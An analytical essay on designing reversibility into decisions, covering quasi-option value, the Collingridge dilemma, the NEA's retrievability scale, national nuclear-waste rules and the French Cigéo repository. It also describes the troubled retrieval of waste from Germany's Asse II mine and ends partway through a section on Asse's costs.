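# Reversibility designed into other technologies: nuclear waste, drug approval, adaptive management and what carries over to AI

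## What it takes to be able to undo a decision

Reversibility, in technology and public policy, is the ability to revisit and change a decision after acting on it. Most institutions have some of this ability by default. Parliaments repeal statutes, regulators withdraw licences, and companies recall products. In a few fields, people have also planned how to reverse a decision before acting on it. Engineers have designed nuclear waste stores so that a later generation could take the waste out. Drug regulators have approved medicines on condition that the maker proves the benefit afterwards, and river managers have run dams as experiments. Such an arrangement is an undo option, meaning a right and a means, arranged before acting, to reverse the action later.

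An institution can keep the right to undo a decision but lose the practical means to do it. Suppose that two town councils each close a high street to cars for a year's trial, and that each resolution lets the council reopen the street at any time. One council sets out planters and leaves the traffic lights standing. The other digs up the carriageway, sells the lights and lets the bus company redraw its routes. After a year, the first council can reopen its street with two workers and a forklift. The second still has the right to reopen its street, but it would need a construction budget, a contractor and a new deal with the bus company, so it may well decide to keep the street closed.

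"Undoing" also covers three different things. The council can reverse its decision by voting to end the closure. It can remove the object by taking the planters away. Or it can try to restore the earlier state by bringing back the shop that closed in March because its customers came by car. Achieving one of these doesn't achieve the next. People who work on radioactive waste have had to make such distinctions. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, separates the decision from the object in the title of its *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011). Bergen, writing on the same subject, sets a more demanding standard, under which a technology is reversible only if people can both stop it and undo its undesirable consequences. When they can't undo a consequence, they sometimes offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund, but the original effect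 remains.

### The value of waiting

The economic case for keeping options open goes back to 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article on what he called the irreversibility effect, found a flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of environmental cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest to explain the idea.

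A government deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland knows what the crops will be worth but not what the forest is worth, because the trees might hold valuable genetic information or very little. The usual analysis is to average the forest's high and low values, compare that average with the value of the crops, and choose the larger. This leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now, finding out its value, and then deciding. In the chapter's numbers, a government that waits and finds the forest valuable will keep it, for a total of 320 against 140 from clearing. If the forest turns out poor, the government clears it and gets 140 instead of 60. A government that cleared the forest at the start can never get the 320.

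Quasi-option value is the value of being able to act on later information in this way. The OECD chapter defines it as the expected value of waiting, minus the larger of the expected values of developing now and preserving for good. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a real prospect of learning. If nobody will know more next year, delay gains nothing. Quasi-option value measures how much better a decision becomes when the decision-maker takes account of the chance to learn. It is not an extra benefit of preserving the forest, although the OECD chapter criticizes the literature for often treating it as one.

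There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. The chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered far less than ordinary valuation questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the cost of committing now, rather than waiting a year and possibly learning more, came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. The two results differ widely, and we can't infer much from either about dams or drugs.

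The argument can also favour acting early. The OECD chapter points out that two irreversible things compete in climate policy, the money sunk into cutting emissions and the warming that continues while governments wait. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, concludes that early precautions may be the way to keep options open in this case, so it is sensible to act first and then learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

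### Launching with a way back

In Arrow and Fisher's example, a forest can't be restored once the government has cleared it, so the only way to keep the option open is to wait. With an undo option, the government could act now and keep the right to stop. Sunstein lists the financial equivalent, the right to abandon a project at a fixed price, among the standard kinds of option. An invented example shows roughly how good such a right has to be before acting is better than waiting.

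A hypothetical project earns 10 now and later proves either good or bad. It has a 0.6 chance of being good, in which case it is then worth 100. It has a 0.4 chance of being bad, in which case it then loses 120 unless somebody ends it at an exit cost of 20. The exit cost is the cost of the reversal, whoever pays it.

If the launch is irreversible, its expected value is:

10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 10 + 60 − 48 = 22

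That is positive, so a simple cost-benefit test says to go ahead. Now suppose the owner waits, finds out for free whether the project is good, and launches only if it is. The owner gives up the early 10 and avoids the loss altogether:

(0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) = 60

Finally, suppose the owner launches now with an undo option. If the project is bad, using the option costs 20 but avoids a loss of 120, which saves 100. The probability that the project is bad is 0.4. Let *q* be the probability that the owner uses the option when it is needed. The option then adds 0.4 × 100 × *q*, or 40*q*, which raises the expected value of the launch from 22 to 22 + 40*q*.

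Launching beats waiting if 22 + 40*q* is more than 60, so *q* must exceed 0.95. If the undo option always works (*q* = 1), launching is worth 62, which is 2 more than waiting. If it works nine times in ten, launching is worth 58, and the owner should wait.

The 0.95 threshold depends on the assumptions, and changing even one of them moves it a long way, so it is not a good rule of thumb.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Value of launching with an undo option | *q* needed for launching to win |
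|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 22 + 40*q* | above 0.95 |
| The project earns 30 at the start instead of 10 | 60 | 42 + 40*q* | above 0.45 |
| Delay cuts the good outcome from 100 to 80 | 48 | 22 + 40*q* | above 0.65 |
| The exit cost is 40 instead of 20 | 60 | 22 + 32*q* | none is high enough |
| The reversal comes after 60 of the loss has already happened | 60 | 22 + 16*q* | none is high enough |
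| Waiting reveals nothing | 12 + 40*q* | 22 + 40*q* | any, even 0 |

The rows on exit cost and late reversal matter most for real undo options. In both, the owner keeps the right to stop and uses it every time, yet launching is still a mistake. The last row favors launching now, because an owner who learns nothing by waiting will launch later with no more information and the same undo option, and will have lost the early 10.

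Economists would put two different figures on the value of information here. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the gain over the best choice open to somebody who must decide once and for all today, which is 60 − 22 = 38. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing with learning minus the value of postponing without it. Without learning, a postponed launch is worth 60 − 48 = 12, so Traeger's figure is 60 − 12 = 48. Traeger calls the 38 the Dixit-Pindyck option value, after two economists who applied the theory of financial options to investment. Waiting is the better choice under both definitions in this case. The difference matters mainly to somebody who wants to take a number from one study and use it in another.

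### When the evidence comes only from use

The example's most generous assumption is that the owner can find out the truth without launching. That may be fair for a forest survey, but it often isn't for a new technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the best-known statement of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes the core of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects appear only as firms build it, sell it at scale and work it into social and economic life.

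Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge calls this dependence entrenchment.

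Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless at the early stage, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. He defined these as decisions where mistakes do little damage and people can find and fix them quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his warning signs that a technology fails this test: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, among other cases. Many small units leave more room to change course than a few big ones, but they lose some economies of scale.

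Croy objects that correctability costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to buy, and this depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. But Collingridge had said that nobody can know that at an early stage. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it. Croy therefore recommends only that some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

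In the worked example, each of them is right about different numbers. An engineer can look at the design and say something useful about the exit cost and whether the machinery for reversal will work. The 0.4 and the 120 depend on the world outside, and the owner needs some estimate of them to tell whether the undo option is worth buying. Collingridge adds the last row of the table to the economists' case. If the harm will show up only in use, waiting is a poor substitute for an undo option, and it makes sense to start small and keep the means of stopping.

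### Four questions to ask of an undo option

The *q* of the example stands for a chain of events, and any link can fail. Four questions cover the chain and what lies at the end of it:

1. What evidence triggers the reversal?
2. Who may order it?
3. Do the means and the money still exist?
4. What has changed meanwhile that reversal cannot restore?

A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that is supposed to start a reversal or a change of course. For example, a council testing a street closure could commit to reopening the street if shop takings fall by 15% over six months. A commitment to reopen it "if the trial is unsuccessful" is too vague to be a trigger, because the council can keep arguing about whether the trial has succeeded. A good trigger also needs someone to collect the data on takings.

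The people who can order a reversal are often the ones who made the original decision, and they have reasons not to reverse it. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's worry about dogmatism, by which he meant the ways that groups with a stake in an entrenched technology escape criticism, often with the help of experts they commissioned. They also fault him for never saying how to decide which affected people should get a voice. It also matters what happens if nobody decides. A street closure that expires after a year unless the council renews it puts the burden on the people who want to keep it, while one that continues until the council ends it puts the burden on the people who want the cars back.

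The ability to undo a decision can lapse without anybody voting to give it up. Staff leave, equipment rusts, funding ends, and the project becomes more expensive to exit as other things come to depend on it.

Undoing a decision takes all of these requirements, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the evidence arrives in time with a probability of 0.98, somebody with the authority then acts on it with a probability of 0.98, and the means then work with a probability of 0.98. The probability of undoing the decision is about 0.94, which is below the threshold in the original example.

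The question about lasting change is how much a successful reversal saves. In one sense every loss is permanent, even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work, but nobody designs policy around that. Sunstein, who gives the tennis example, distinguishes two more serious meanings. The first is what economists call lost flexibility. A regulator can put a price on flexibility and should be willing to pay something in advance to keep it. The second is the loss of something different in kind from whatever might replace it, and his main example is an extinct species. He argues that a single scale of value misdescribes such a loss, though he doesn't claim that such things are infinitely valuable. Paying an exit cost can stop the project that destroyed the habitat, but it can't restore the species.

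## Nuclear waste repositories designed for retrieval

A geological repository is a network of tunnels, several hundred metres underground, for radioactive waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. The solid waste is sealed in a container and placed in a short tunnel or hole called a disposal cell. The operator later packs clay or another fill around the container. Once the operator has sealed the last shaft, the container, fill and rock should hold the waste without guards, pumps or repairs. Engineers call this passive safety. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), regulators grant the final licence only if they judge that the site will protect people without active oversight.

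Zuidema, Crossland and colleagues, writing for European waste organisations, report that "disposal" generally means leaving waste in a facility with no intention of retrieving it and no reliance on later surveillance. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) advises countries that do want the material back to keep it in interim storage instead. The builders of a retrievable repository therefore make it possible to recover the waste but expect never to do so.

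National programmes that provide for retrieval cite humility about the future, extra assurance of safety, and the public's wish not to be locked in. The last may matter most. The NEA found that people often cared less about easy retrieval than about avoiding irreversible steps and keeping a say in later decisions. There is also a practical reason, because if the public refuses an irreversible repository, the waste stays in stores that somebody has to look after indefinitely. In France the idea is about as old as the policy of deep disposal. Laponche (2024), in *Cigéo Réversibilité et récupérabilité dans la demande d'autorisation de création*, traces it to the Castaing commission, which favoured deep disposal in the early 1980s on condition that later generations could reverse the choice.

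The NEA defines reversibility as the ability in principle to reverse decisions while a repository is being developed, and retrievability as the ability in principle to recover waste already inside it. It calls the actions themselves reversal and retrieval. The distinction is useful because a programme can claim retrievability for decades without retrieving any waste.

### The retrievability scale

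A Nuclear Energy Agency working group drew up a six-stage scale to explain the trade-off to the public. The scale, which appears in the agency's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), follows a package of waste from storage to the distant future.

| Where the package is | How to get it back | What provides passive safety | What people still have to do |
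|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In storage | Take it out, as the store's design allows | The solid waste form and its container | Run and guard the store |
| 2. In an open disposal cell | Reverse the steps that put it there | As before, plus hundreds of metres of rock and the built cell | Run, monitor and guard the repository |
| 3. In a sealed cell | Do preparatory work underground, then remove it | As before, plus fill or a seal at the cell | Maintain the tunnels that lead to the seal |
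| 4. In a sealed zone | Dig out the access tunnels again | As before, plus filled access tunnels | Guard the site and keep detailed records |
| 5. In a closed repository | Dig new access from the surface and build new facilities | As before, plus sealed shafts | Keep records and watch the site for as long as possible |
| 6. In the distant future | Mine the waste, because the package is decaying | The rock and the remaining barriers, with much less radioactivity to contain | Preserve the memory of the site, for example with markers |

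Retrieval gets harder as passive safety increases because the seals that keep groundwater away from a container also block a retrieval crew's access to it. Up to stage 3, the crew can still walk or drive to the cell through working tunnels, but from stage 4 it has to dig.

The scale is qualitative and gives neither durations nor costs in euros, so it cannot be used to determine an exit cost. Packages also move along the scale at different speeds. Older waste may already lie behind filled tunnels while the operator is still lowering new waste into open cells. The claim that "the repository is reversible" could then be true of the newest waste but much less true of the oldest.

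The NEA counts even waste at stage 6 as retrievable, since a determined society could mine it like ore, and so treats retrievability as a matter of degree. A promise of retrievability therefore means little without a stated duration and a limit on the effort retrieval may take.

Funding is a weak point at every stage after the first. An operator who removes a few faulty packages during normal work pays for this from the basic budget. Removing a large part of the waste is generally a new activity that needs a new licence, and according to the NEA's brochure, the funds would come only once someone decided to do it. Even if a later generation had every right to retrieve the waste, it would need licensed buildings to receive and process it, and might have to build them before bringing up the first container.

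### What national rules require

Regulators from eight countries described their rules at a conference in Reims in 2010, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2015) compares them. The rules differ mainly in when the obligation to keep waste retrievable ends.

Under the Swiss Nuclear Energy Act, the operator must be able to retrieve waste "without undue effort" until final closure, which follows a monitoring phase. The containers must stay strong enough to be retrieved until then. Anyone applying for a construction licence must submit a retrieval plan that includes the radiation dose workers and neighbours would receive. The operator must remove the waste if the barriers show signs of failing during operation, repair is impossible, and long-term safety is no longer assured. This rule is close to a trigger because it connects an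 observation to an action, although people could argue for years over what counts as a sign of failure.

The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 requires a repository design that permits retrieval during "an appropriate period of operation" for safety, environmental or economic reasons. The economic reason is that spent reactor fuel might one day be a resource. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires that the waste stay retrievable while the operator is placing it and checking that the repository performs as predicted. The Environmental Protection Agency went further by requiring that most of the waste remain removable for a reasonable time after disposal. It explained in 1985 that it wanted to make recovery not "easy or cheap, but merely possible".

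German regulators distinguish retrievability, a planned option that lasts until the operator seals the shafts or ramps, from recovery, an emergency measure after that point. To allow recovery, the containers must stay fit to handle for 500 years after closure. The Finnish government likewise stated that retrieval should be feasible after closure, for as long as the engineered barriers have to contain the waste almost completely. A Finnish applicant had to show that retrieval was technically feasible and estimate its cost.

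The German rule for the period after closure needs little upkeep. A manufacturer builds a container that lasts, and no later official has to keep a tunnel open or keep funding it. But the rule only preserves retrieval at stage 5, which requires new shafts. The Swiss rule preserves much easier retrieval, but somebody has to maintain the site throughout.

Article 3 of France's 1991 law (Ineris, *Loi du 30 décembre 1991*, 1991) allowed deep storage of dangerous products only for a limited time and required the owner to remove them when the permit expired. It left the conditions for unlimited permits to a later law. Removal was the default, but this could be changed, as it was at Stocamine, a French store for toxic waste that became permanent. In 2006 Parliament chose deep disposal for the most radioactive waste and asked that it be reversible for at least 100 years, according to a ministerial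 answer to the Assemblée nationale. In the July 2016 debate (Assemblée nationale, 2016), a speaker recalled that the 2006 law had left the conditions of reversibility to a further law.

That law followed within weeks. Its final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016), defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Reversibility includes being able to recover waste packages, in ways and for a period consistent with the plan for operating and closing the site.

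The licence must set a minimum period of reversibility of at least 100 years. But the law ties the recovery of packages to the closure plan, so it doesn't seem to guarantee that every package will stay equally easy to reach for a century. On a plain reading, an operator could fill the tunnels around one group of cells in year 60, leaving that waste at stage 4, and the repository would still count as reversible.

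The law is more demanding about the order of decisions:

- The first operating licence covers only a pilot phase, during which every package must remain easy to retrieve and the operator must carry out retrieval tests.
- After the pilot phase, the operator reports on the results. The safety regulator, a national evaluation commission and local authorities give their opinions, and Parliament's technology assessment office examines the file.
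- The government must then present a bill that adapts the conditions of reversibility. The regulator can authorise full operation only if the repository meets them.
- Reviews of reversibility take place at least every five years, and only an Act of Parliament can authorise final closure.

These steps set two different defaults. The repository can't go into full operation unless someone acts after the pilot phase, but its tunnels stay open at the end of its life unless someone acts to close them. The law sets dates for reviews but doesn't specify any finding that would oblige anyone to retrieve the waste.

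### Getting a package out again

Retrieving a package from an open cell roughly reverses the steps used to place it there. A machine has to reach the container, grip it and pull it along the cell. The cell's lining must keep the surrounding rock from slowly closing the gap around the container, and the container must not be so corroded that it breaks when pulled. Outside the cell, the crew needs ventilation, power and protection from radiation.

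Designers can make retrieval easier with longer-lasting containers, a longer wait before closing the tunnels, and fill that is easier to remove. The NEA lists these measures and warns that they must not weaken the repository itself. This can be difficult. For example, bentonite clay swells when wet, which closes the gaps around a container and slows the movement of water, but also makes the container harder to take out.

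Engineers have tested parts of the retrieval process. In Sweden's Äspö underground laboratory, a team removed bentonite rings as practice for retrieving a package. In France in 2008, engineers in the European ESDRED programme retrieved a package for high-level waste from a simulated cell. The NEA's 2011 report shows both tests in photographs. Andra, the French waste agency, has since begun building its first demonstration cell for intermediate-level waste in its laboratory in eastern France, according to its *Cigéo : toucher du doigt la réalité des alvéoles MA-VL*.

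The completed tests are good evidence that the machinery can work on a package in a mock-up, but weak evidence about retrieval a century after burial, when the rock has moved, the metal has corroded and the machine's designers are dead. The tests also involve one package or one set of rings, while a real retrieval could involve thousands of packages, all of which would have to be stored somewhere. No repository has yet shown that it can retrieve its waste on that scale after decades underground. The operator of Asse II, a German salt mine, has to attempt something like this with waste that its predecessors intended to leave there permanently.

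Most national rules require less than that. According to the NEA's brochure, regulations require at most an argument that retrieval could be done. The 2015 comparison describes stricter rules in Switzerland, where the operator must test the techniques for removing fill and retrieving packages and show that they are reliable.

### Cigéo

Andra plans to build the Cigéo repository 500 metres underground at Bure, in eastern France. The repository would hold 10,000 cubic metres of high-level waste and 73,000 of long-lived intermediate-level waste, according to a newswire report on the news site Modern Ghana. Andra applied for a licence in January 2023.

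The official cost estimate for the Cigéo deep repository covers 151 years, from design to closure. Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires : le coût du projet de stockage profond Cigéo enfle* reports that the first phase of works should last about 20 years and that the first waste packages would arrive from 2050.

In 2026 the government raised that estimate from €25 billion to €33.36 billion. Much of the increase is inflation, because the old figure used 2012 prices and the new one uses 2025 prices. Andra calculates that prices rose by 20% to 30% in between, depending on the item. If that range applied to the whole €25 billion, inflation would explain roughly €5 billion to €7.5 billion of the €8.36 billion rise, and the rest would be a real increase.

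The estimate also determines how much money the waste producers, mainly the electricity company EDF, the fuel company Orano and the Atomic Energy Commission, must set aside. If France follows the general practice that the NEA describes, today's producers will save for disposal, and whoever decides on a large retrieval will have to pay for it. The Finnish rule at least required the applicant to estimate the cost of retrieval in advance.

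The licence procedure has moved quickly this year. Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs* reports that about 60 citizens and 28 associations asked a court in Nancy to suspend the public inquiry. They wanted at least 90 days instead of 45 to study a file of more than 10,000 pages, and feared the government would approve the project before the 2027 presidential election. The court found no extreme urgency and let the inquiry proceed. The inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July, including an extension. According to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo : L'avis favorable de la commission d'enquête*, the commissioners counted 3,166 contributions, including 1,528 in favour and 1,548 against.

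In September the commissioners gave a favourable opinion, as Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires : avis favorable de la commission d'enquête pour Cigéo* (2026) reports. According to La Gazette France, they attached two reservations, both about reversibility. They want Andra's reversibility reviews to go to Parliament every five years, and they want to limit the pilot phase to 6,000 packages and a smaller area underground. The limit is sensible because, if the pilot goes badly, the operator would have to bring up at most 6,000 packages, all from cells that the law requires to be easy to reach. The commissioners also recommended further work on long-term storage, which would make it more likely that any retrieved waste has somewhere to go.

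The government should next send a draft decree to the safety regulator and then to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to La Gazette France, this will probably happen before the election. Modern Ghana reported before the inquiry that the final decision would come no earlier than late 2027 or early 2028.

Sending the reviews to Parliament will help only if they contain something to act on. Andra promised in 2021–22 to consult on how to organise them. Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), from the national association of local nuclear information committees, describes the aim as defining the reviews' role, what they should produce, and how they should inform decisions about waste. These questions were still open ten years after the law made the reviews compulsory. The NEA advises agreeing on the criteria for going back before the decision has to be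 made.

Some critics doubt that there will be much to review. A French parliamentary commission on nuclear safety concluded that reversibility seemed possible only in the very first decades of operation. Opponents of the project reproduce the passage in Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*. France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, told the commission that recovering the packages was technically unthinkable. That claim is too strong, given the test in 2008 and because mining is always possible. The commission's doubt is harder to dismiss because it matches the NEA's scale, on which retrieval gets harder as the operator fills the tunnels. The legal minimum of a century extends well beyond the first decades.

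Cigéo also fits Collingridge's description of a technology that is hard to correct. By the time the pilot phase can test retrieval with real waste, France will have spent around 20 years and an estimated €9.74 billion on initial construction. The waste would still be easy to retrieve at that point, but the decision to build a repository at Bure would be much harder to reverse, because abandoning the site would mean writing off the surface buildings, shafts and access tunnels.

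### Do open tunnels make the waste less safe?

Engineers design a repository to be safe once it is sealed. If a society keeps it open for easy retrieval and then abandons it because of war, bankruptcy or neglect, the waste is left in an unfinished system with open routes to the surface. The NEA's 2015 comparison describes this danger and notes that a longer open period increases the risk of abandonment.

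The total chance of abandonment grows with every decade of delay. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 each year, to take a figure purely for illustration, the total would be about 9.5% over 100 years and about 14% over 150 years. Nobody knows the true annual figure. In the meantime, the generation that inherits the choice also has to ventilate the tunnels, guard them and account for the nuclear material. Workers who retrieve waste would also face radiation hazards, which could exceed the harm they were trying to prevent.

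Supporters of reversibility reply that the operator can close the repository in steps, filling, monitoring and sealing one section before moving to the next. At each step, the authorities decide whether to continue or go back. By the time of final closure, several generations will have confirmed the decision. The NEA also insists that the safety of a closed section must not depend on being able to retrieve the waste. This guards against the temptation to approve a doubtful design because someone could take the waste out later.

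The reply is partly right. Stepwise closure lets the operator learn from the first sections before filling the rest, and it reduces the waste exposed if society abandons the site, because only the unsealed sections are left open. But it doesn't give any single package both easy retrieval and full passive safety, because the seal that makes the package passively safe also makes it hard to retrieve.

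The strength of the objection also depends on the alternative. An open repository is less safe and more expensive to look after than one the operator seals promptly, but it may well be safer than leaving the waste in surface stores, which also need guards and repairs and have no rock above them. Supporters who say that the public will accept only a reversible repository are comparing it with surface storage. If they are right about the public, getting the waste underground justifies the added risk of open tunnels. If people would have accepted prompt closure, the open period needs some other justification, such as a specific thing that the operator expects to learn.

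Stepwise closure also depends on a final decision to seal the repository, which in France will require an Act of Parliament more than a century from now. Politicians may then find it easier to renew the maintenance budget than to vote to seal the waste in permanently. French safety requirements partly address this problem. The 2015 comparison reports that the applicant must propose and justify a maximum period for which retrievability does not compromise safety, alongside the legal minimum. That gives Parliament a date by which it should close the site, but the tunnels will stay open past that date unless Parliament votes to close them.

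## Asse II: retrieving waste that was buried for good

Asse II, a salt mine in Lower Saxony that is more than a hundred years old, holds about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. Workers put the drums there between 1967 and 1978, and nobody arranged a way to retrieve them. The mine was officially a research site, but from 1971 it served in practice as a final repository, according to the news report *Atommüllbergung aus Asse*. Under current German law, the waste should be removed before the mine closes. BGE, a federally owned company, is responsible for the removal and will have to sink a new shaft and dig a second mine beside the first.

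The waste fills about 47,000 cubic metres in 13 chambers, at depths of 511, 725 and 750 metres. Wheel loaders tipped some of the drums into the old workings, as taz's *Ärger um die Atommüllfässer in der Asse* reports. Workers loaded the intermediate-level chamber, at 511 metres, from a room directly above it, so the drums piled up in a cone. BGE's *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), a progress report from July, describes the cone as 5.6 metres high and about 20 metres across. A machine will have to pick drums out of this heap, whereas at Cigéo it would pull containers out of a lined cell one after another.

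### Salt water and moving rock

Miners at Asse worked a narrow ridge of salt and, as BGE (2025) notes, dug to within a few metres of the overlying rock. Salt deforms slowly under pressure, so the pillars between the chambers shorten, ceilings crack, and the thin wall of salt between the mine and the wet rock outside loosens. Salt water has been coming through that wall since 1988. The neighbouring mines, Asse I and Asse III, flooded long ago, and their operators abandoned them.

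The inflow is small, at about 12.5 cubic metres a day. The water is already saturated with rock salt, so it dissolves little more of that, but it can dissolve the potash minerals in the mine. The main danger is a sudden increase that the pumps can't handle, which would make an orderly closure impossible. In 2009, the radiation protection office that had just taken over the mine ordered a safety review, which concluded that nobody could rule out such an increase.

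The mine was poorly equipped for this because the previous operator had been preparing to close it and had spent very little on buildings, machinery or tunnels. The operator had planned to flood the workings with a magnesium chloride solution and leave the waste where it was. Environmental groups and scientists critical of nuclear power objected that the waste would eventually come into contact with groundwater. In 2013 the Bundestag passed the "Asse law", now section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires BGE to close the mine without delay and makes it the legal aim to retrieve the waste before closure.

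The federal government explains in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026) that the law also requires BGE to stop the retrieval if it can't keep within the radiation limits or keep the mine safe to work in. An inflow that miners can no longer control would be one such case. BGE decides whether to stop, the federal nuclear waste regulator checks the decision before it takes effect, and the state environment ministry then decides how to close the mine.

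This settles who may order a change of course, but the criteria for ordering one are still unsettled. BGE inherited draft criteria for an "uncontrollable" inflow from its predecessor in 2017 and has been revising them with regulators ever since. In October 2025 the federal environment ministry sent the latest draft to an expert commission, which was still working on it in July 2026. BGE will finish the criteria only after the commission is done. Until then, the people in charge would have only a draft to use in judging whether a sudden increase, such as a doubling of the inflow, was an emergency.

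### From exploration to storage

The first step is to find out what is down there. BGE and its predecessor spent more than five years drilling into and around one chamber at the 750-metre level. Exploring a second chamber took from 2023 to 2025, even though BGE had reduced the drilling programme. In 2018, BGE applied for permission to lower a camera through an existing hole into the chamber holding intermediate-level waste. It received permission in July 2022 and inspected the chamber in November 2025.

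The camera showed that most of the drums were intact, though some were dented or had loose lids. The roof was in worse condition. Radar showed clearly more cracks than in 2016, and pieces of salt had fallen onto the drums. At the top of the cone, BGE measured 167 millisieverts an hour. A person standing there would exceed the usual annual limit of 20 millisieverts for radiation workers in about seven minutes.

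The second step is to control the water. From 1996, miners caught most of it on a plastic liner 658 metres down and pumped it to the surface, according to BGE's *On the trail of salt water* (2026). The amount they caught there began to fall in August 2022, and by October 2024 the main collection point was dry. The same amount of water was still entering the mine, but it was bypassing the liner and running down towards the waste. Miners caught it at 725 metres, just above the main level of waste chambers. The water picked up mercury on its new route, and one of BGE's two disposal contractors could no longer accept it.

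On 9 March 2026, after months of digging, miners exposed the fissure that carries the water and began collecting at the 658-metre level again, according to BGE's *Asse II mine* (2026). By July the equipment, which BGE called provisional, was catching about 12.5 cubic metres a day, as much as the old liner had, and the boreholes underneath had run dry. Collection had recovered, but the recovery had lasted only four months, after two years in which the water changed course several times.

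BGE has far fewer options if the inflow grows. It wants to be able to dispose of up to 500 cubic metres of water a day in an emergency. It withdrew an application to discharge the water into the river Elbe, dropped the idea of discharging it into a coastal bay after talks with the state water agency, and concluded in April that shipping it out to the North Sea would be illegal. BGE also asked companies to put the water into mines, underground stores or deep wells, and all of them refused.

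The third step is emergency planning. BGE takes precautions now to make flooding less likely and less harmful. Since 2017 it has pumped about 142,000 cubic metres of a special concrete into empty spaces, and it has finished 50 of 84 planned barriers against the flow of water. If the mine started to flood, workers would fill selected waste chambers and the remaining tunnels, seal the shafts, and pump in up to 1.2 million cubic metres of magnesium chloride solution. This solution doesn't attack the salts in the mine, so it would support the rock and slow the spread of radioactive material.

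Construction comes only after that. The existing tunnels beside the waste chambers are too badly damaged to use, so BGE has to dig its way back in, as at stage 4 of the Nuclear Energy Agency's scale. It plans a new shaft, Asse 5, east of the old ones, and a retrieval mine connecting it to the chambers. BGE's *Planungsstand zur Errichtung Schacht Asse 5* (2026) estimates that the retrieval mine will have about 4.7 kilometres of tunnels and require excavating about 250,000 cubic metres of salt. Its designers had assumed a uniform body of rock salt, but they had to revise that assumption completely after test drilling.

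Remotely operated machines would then lift the drums out of the chambers. BGE is testing an excavator and several kinds of drum gripper. Workers would pack the waste in airlocks at the chambers, move it through the new tunnels and send it up the shaft to a treatment plant and an interim store. BGE owns only about half the land it needs for those two buildings, and a local landowners' association has not agreed to sell. The waste would later have to move to a permanent disposal site, which Germany doesn't have ready.

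### How far the schedule has slipped

In 2020, BGE planned to start retrieving the waste in 2033. In March 2026 a spokeswoman said that BGE could no longer name a serious starting date. On 14 April, BGE said in *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) that 2033 was "no longer realistically feasible" and that it couldn't yet give a new date. It expects the winding gear of the new shaft to be ready in 2039. BGE blames difficult geology, delays in buying land for the exploratory drilling, and time estimates in the 2020 plan that detailed planning has since replaced.

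The delay to retrieval is six years plus the time it takes to dig 4.7 kilometres of tunnel and install the machinery. Retrieval was due to start in 2033, but 2039 is the date for a working shaft, and BGE can start digging the retrieval mine only when it has one.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Apply for a licence to retrieve waste from the 511-metre level |
| Early 2029 | Apply for a licence to retrieve waste from the 725-metre level |
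| Early 2031 | Clear the site for the new shaft |
| Early 2033 | Apply for a licence for the treatment plant and interim store |
| Early 2034 | Apply for a licence for the retrieval mine |
| 2039 | Winding gear ready in the new shaft |
| No date | Begin retrieval |

In June, the government gave the Bundestag a list of licensing dates in reply to a question about milestones up to 2035. The list includes no application to retrieve waste from the 750-metre level, which has 11 of the 13 chambers. The 511-metre chamber, which is to be emptied first, holds 1,301 drums, about 1% of the total.

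BGE submitted one application in June 2025, for the shaft and its connection to the old mine. The application is incomplete, and BGE will add the missing documents over the coming years (BGE 2025). By law, the licensing authority has six months to decide once the file is complete.

### What it costs and who pays

The federal budget pays for Asse. According to figures the government gave the Bundestag, BGE spent about €739 million on the mine from 2022 to 2025 and planned to spend another €269 million in 2026.

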